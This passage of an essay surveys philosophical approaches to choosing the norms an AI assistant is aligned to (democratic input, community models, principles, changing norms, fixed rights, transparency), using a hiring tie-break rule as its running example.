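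Some of this criticism applies more to what companies claim than to what they do. On the extension account, a rater who guesses what the employer wants is doing the job correctly. The company is at fault when it presents the result as humanity's values, and Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company credits experts or the public with decisions it has kept for itself. The proposed alternative also leaves a gap, because legislatures take years to act and are unlikely to rule on every request an employer might make. In the meantime, the assistant will either draft the tie-break rule or decline to, and both responses apply somebody's norm.

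### The affected public

An alternative is to let the people affected decide. Gabriel (2020) sets out the democratic case in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. Under majority voting, more people tend to live under rules they have endorsed, and every vote counts equally. A vote can also make a principle legitimate, which is more than showing that there are good reasons for it. Coyne thinks a random, representative group of raters could act as a "mini-legislature", but only if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. OpenAI's public survey did not meet that condition, because employees chose which proposals to adopt.

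Majorities can be unfair. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if most raters don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy is to give more weight to the people a harm would affect most directly, since they tend to know more about it. When raters seriously disagree, a developer could even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

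This works better for slurs than for the tie-break rule. The rule directly affects both applicants from the disadvantaged group and the applicants who would lose to them. If the strongest objector had a veto, either side could block the other's preferred answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue for involving many kinds of people because a varied group finds mistakes that a uniform group misses. This argument doesn't depend on the majority's right to rule. People in different social positions notice different things, and they often discover a blind spot only when they compare points of view. Their example is primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy concentrated on males until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. If asked about the tie-break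 rule, a rejected applicant might explain that the scoring test rewards expensive schooling, while someone hired under a similar rule might describe colleagues who doubted her ability.

González Barman and colleagues therefore want a panel with diverse perspectives to write the raters' instructions and rule on hard cases. They also suggest that developers could stop asking each rater to be balanced. Some raters could judge from a liberal position and others from a conservative one, so that their ratings pull the model in different directions.

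A varied panel helps most when there is a mistake to find. After hearing everyone, its members could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether past disadvantage justifies a preference now. The developer would then need a way to combine their judgements, and a single reward score would hide the disagreement again. Someone also has to decide which views the panel may include. González Barman and colleagues would not let racist or sexist values guide the instructions, and they propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary because many countries accept it, at least in law. That would exclude an open racist, but it wouldn't settle the tie-break rule, since both sides could cite the Declaration's protection against discrimination.

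### A model for each community

People would have less to argue about if they did not have to share a model. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, an online forum post that its author calls unrefined notes, proposes separate models for separate communities. Each community's feedback would keep adjusting its own model, and some feedback from all of humanity would keep every model within tolerable limits. A religious community's assistant could endorse its observances, but the feedback from all of humanity would make it difficult for the assistant to endorse terrorism.

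Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour many AI systems serving different ends. They argue that disagreement causes few problems when a system hardly affects outsiders, because each party can run its own. This argument is convincing for a meal planner or a prayer guide. Norms of fairness are a harder case because they concern how people treat one another. An employer could choose an assistant that favours or opposes the tie-break rule, but the applicants have no say in the choice.

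Communities also contain dissenters. If a community leaves all its land to sons, a daughter who asks its model whether that is fair may get an answer learned from her brothers' feedback. The post raises this concern too, and says training shouldn't punish people for holding unpopular views. Much therefore depends on the limits that apply to every community, and somebody has to set them for people who disagree.

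### Preferences and principles

Letting the public or each community decide usually means collecting people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for training, however fairly a developer combines them. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Someone may be unable to say whether an equal division of an estate matters more than peace in the family, but a reward model has to give each answer a number.

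People's answers also depend on how they understand the question. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. This measures expected enjoyment, and the same users might answer differently if asked whether the model should write such stories, considering the law and the copyright owners. Similarly, an employer's preference for the tie-break rule doesn't show what applicants are owed.

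Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social roles and that the people with a stake in each system would negotiate. For a general assistant, the standard would be that of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, admits uncertainty about them and avoids harming other people. They add that RLHF already works partly like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they want it for themselves, which makes their preferences data about a standard.

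A standard for good assistants still has to cover contested cases. Whether a good assistant would draft the tie-break rule depends on whether the rule wrongs the applicants who lose under it, and people already disagreed about that.

Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone with evidence and argument, so building it into powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values can accept, possibly for different reasons. One candidate is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Another approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. A third is to choose principles through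 voting and public discussion.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling argue that human intentions and the familiar goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are incomplete and badly justified targets for AI alignment. According to the abstract of a University of Oxford talk on this work, AI systems must operate in ways that can be justified to the people they affect, and the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces.

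This is a good answer to the charge of imposing values, but people may agree on the wording of a principle and disagree about its meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but substantial differences over what they meant. People who apply fairness only to procedures might settle a tie between two applicants by drawing lots, while those who also apply it to who gains and loses might favour the disadvantaged applicant. The veil of ignorance helps a little. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind it would give priority to the worst-off, which supports favouring the disadvantaged applicant if that applicant's group really is worse off. But a person behind the veil could also turn out to be a low-income applicant from the majority who loses the job.

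*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) replies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people with bad values may endorse those values through a fair procedure. In some places, for example, giving jobs to relatives is normal, and training a model on local preferences would push it to help. Kazeev and Phan want to set minimum requirements in advance. They argue that models should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that cultures may differ on what those requirements leave open.

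The floor would stop an assistant from falsifying applicants' scores for an employer's nephew. It is less useful for the tie-break rule, because that rule is legal in some countries and illegal in others. Kazeev and Phan don't claim that every law is just.

For cases where no agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using standards that people would agree to if they negotiated. This requires less actual negotiation, but someone has to estimate what absent people would accept. If the developer makes that estimate and nobody can challenge it, the procedure again resembles the extension account.

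These positions can be combined. For the tie-break rule, lawyers could establish what is legal, people on both sides of such decisions could give evidence, and a representative panel could then choose the default within fixed limits. The developer would remain answerable for the result. This process would be slow and expensive, so a developer could use it for only a few important questions. Most judgements would still extend the developer's own, and the developer should say so.

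### Whether models should follow norms that get worse

Even if the right people are involved, they may change their minds. A model that does not track the change applies earlier raters' norms to people who no longer accept them. Tomašev and colleagues cite philosophers who object to treating even one person's preferences as fixed. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform what people value in ways they cannot foresee, and Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves.

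But an assistant that tracks changing norms will also follow them when they become less fair. Suppose that after several years of religious conflict, a country's support for hiring people regardless of religion falls from 80% to 45%. An assistant that used to refuse to help employers screen out a religious minority would start helping. It would be working as intended, and applicants from that minority would be worse off than if the developer had never updated it. Gabriel warns against tying AI "too closely to the morality of the present moment", since people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same. Tomašev and colleagues, whose simulation rewards people for adapting, also acknowledge that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary.

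A developer that resists changes for the worse has to decide which changes those are, and the norms themselves don't settle the question. Many supporters of same-sex marriage see the recent fall in American support as a loss of fairness, while many opponents presumably see it as a correction. To follow only improvements, the developer would have to take a side. Its choices would also depend heavily on who was in charge at the time. A company that trusted the majority view in 1996, when 27% of Americans supported legal recognition, might well have resisted the change that most Americans later endorsed.

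A change in norms can also look like consent when it is closer to resignation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation and want less. If employers reject a minority's applicants for long enough, some of those applicants will stop applying and may tell a pollster that they don't mind. A developer that tracked those answers would be using the effects of discrimination as evidence that the discrimination was fair.

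The case for tracking current norms is therefore much stronger for some uses than for others. When a model is asked what most people think, it should report the current norm, even if that norm is unfair, because a false report helps nobody. Default advice is a harder case, although users can at least argue with it or ask for another view. When a model sorts job applications, the people it rejects usually cannot object, so a change in public opinion alone seems a poor reason to treat them worse.

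### Fixed rights and adjustable defaults

One compromise is to fix certain rights and let everything else follow current norms. In an essay on justice published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that some AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. On this view, an assistant would keep refusing to screen out a religious minority even if most people wanted it to. The tie-break rule could be a default that changes with the law and public opinion.

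Deciding what counts as a right is difficult. Opponents of the tie-break rule will say it violates a right to equal treatment, and supporters will say equal treatment means little without a remedy for past exclusion. Gabriel describes a trade-off between narrow rights and broad ones. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but settle few cases, while rights to goods and services such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Even settled rights may need revision. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue's argument that human rights protect people against standard threats, and new technology can create new ones.

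A developer could make its defaults difficult but not impossible to change, as constitutions usually are. For example, it could change a default only when support for the new norm reached 60%, and change it back only when support fell below 40%. On Gallup's May figures for same-sex marriage, a simple majority rule would have changed the default in 2011, when Gallup first recorded majority support, while the stricter rule would have changed it in 2015. Neither rule would have reversed the change when support later fell from 71% to 65%.

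A four-year delay may be reasonable if it protects against a brief reversal. At the pre-2009 pace of about a point a year, however, the extra ten points would take a decade, and the delay would harm the people waiting for equal treatment. A threshold like this also protects whatever norm is already in place, so it is a deliberate form of value lock-in, although the developer can at least state the terms in advance.

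### Considered judgements

Another compromise is to follow what people think after reflection instead of their first reaction. Ordinary preference training can't do this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a superficial preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes methods designed to represent many views for still treating preferences as uniform and unchanging.

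Kazeev and Phan give a practical reason to prefer considered judgements. People say they want honest and accurate answers, but in the moment they often reward answers that agree with them. An employer might approve of an assistant that praises the tie-break rule, then later wish it had mentioned the legal risk. To collect considered judgements, a developer could give raters arguments from both sides, ask for their reasons, and ask again a month later.

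Reflection doesn't guarantee fairness, though. Gabriel cites Hume's view that someone can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any goal, including a cruel one. A rater could study the arguments for a month and still want to exclude a religious minority. Deliberation may also favour educated people who are used to defending their opinions. Kanwal and Tran point out that it is also unclear whether a person's immediate wants or long-term commitments should have authority. A woman who has always believed in dividing estates equally might feel strongly, after nursing her mother for ten years, that she deserves more, and her immediate judgement may be the better informed.

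### Openness about the norm

A model can also tell users which norm it is applying. The forum post suggests rewarding models for identifying contested views as contested and acknowledging the other side, without pushing users towards either side. If a user has already settled on a premise, the model could simply say that its answer assumes that premise. Kazeev and Phan want models to disclose when a legal requirement has affected an answer, where the law allows, and companies to publish the kinds of legal constraint they apply in each country.

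The assistant could draft the tie-break rule and explain that local law permits it, that some people consider such rules unfair, and that the assistant helped because its developer's default is to help with lawful hiring policies. The employer could then disagree with that default without first having to detect it. Openness would also help outsiders notice when the developer changed the default.

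Deciding what to disclose takes some judgement. A model that attached a warning to every answer about fairness would be tiresome, and a developer that chose which views to call contested would be making a moral decision. Disclosure to the user also doesn't help the applicants, who don't see the conversation. They would learn of the tie-break rule only if the employer published it, for example in the job advertisement, and could challenge it only if the employer or a court would hear them.
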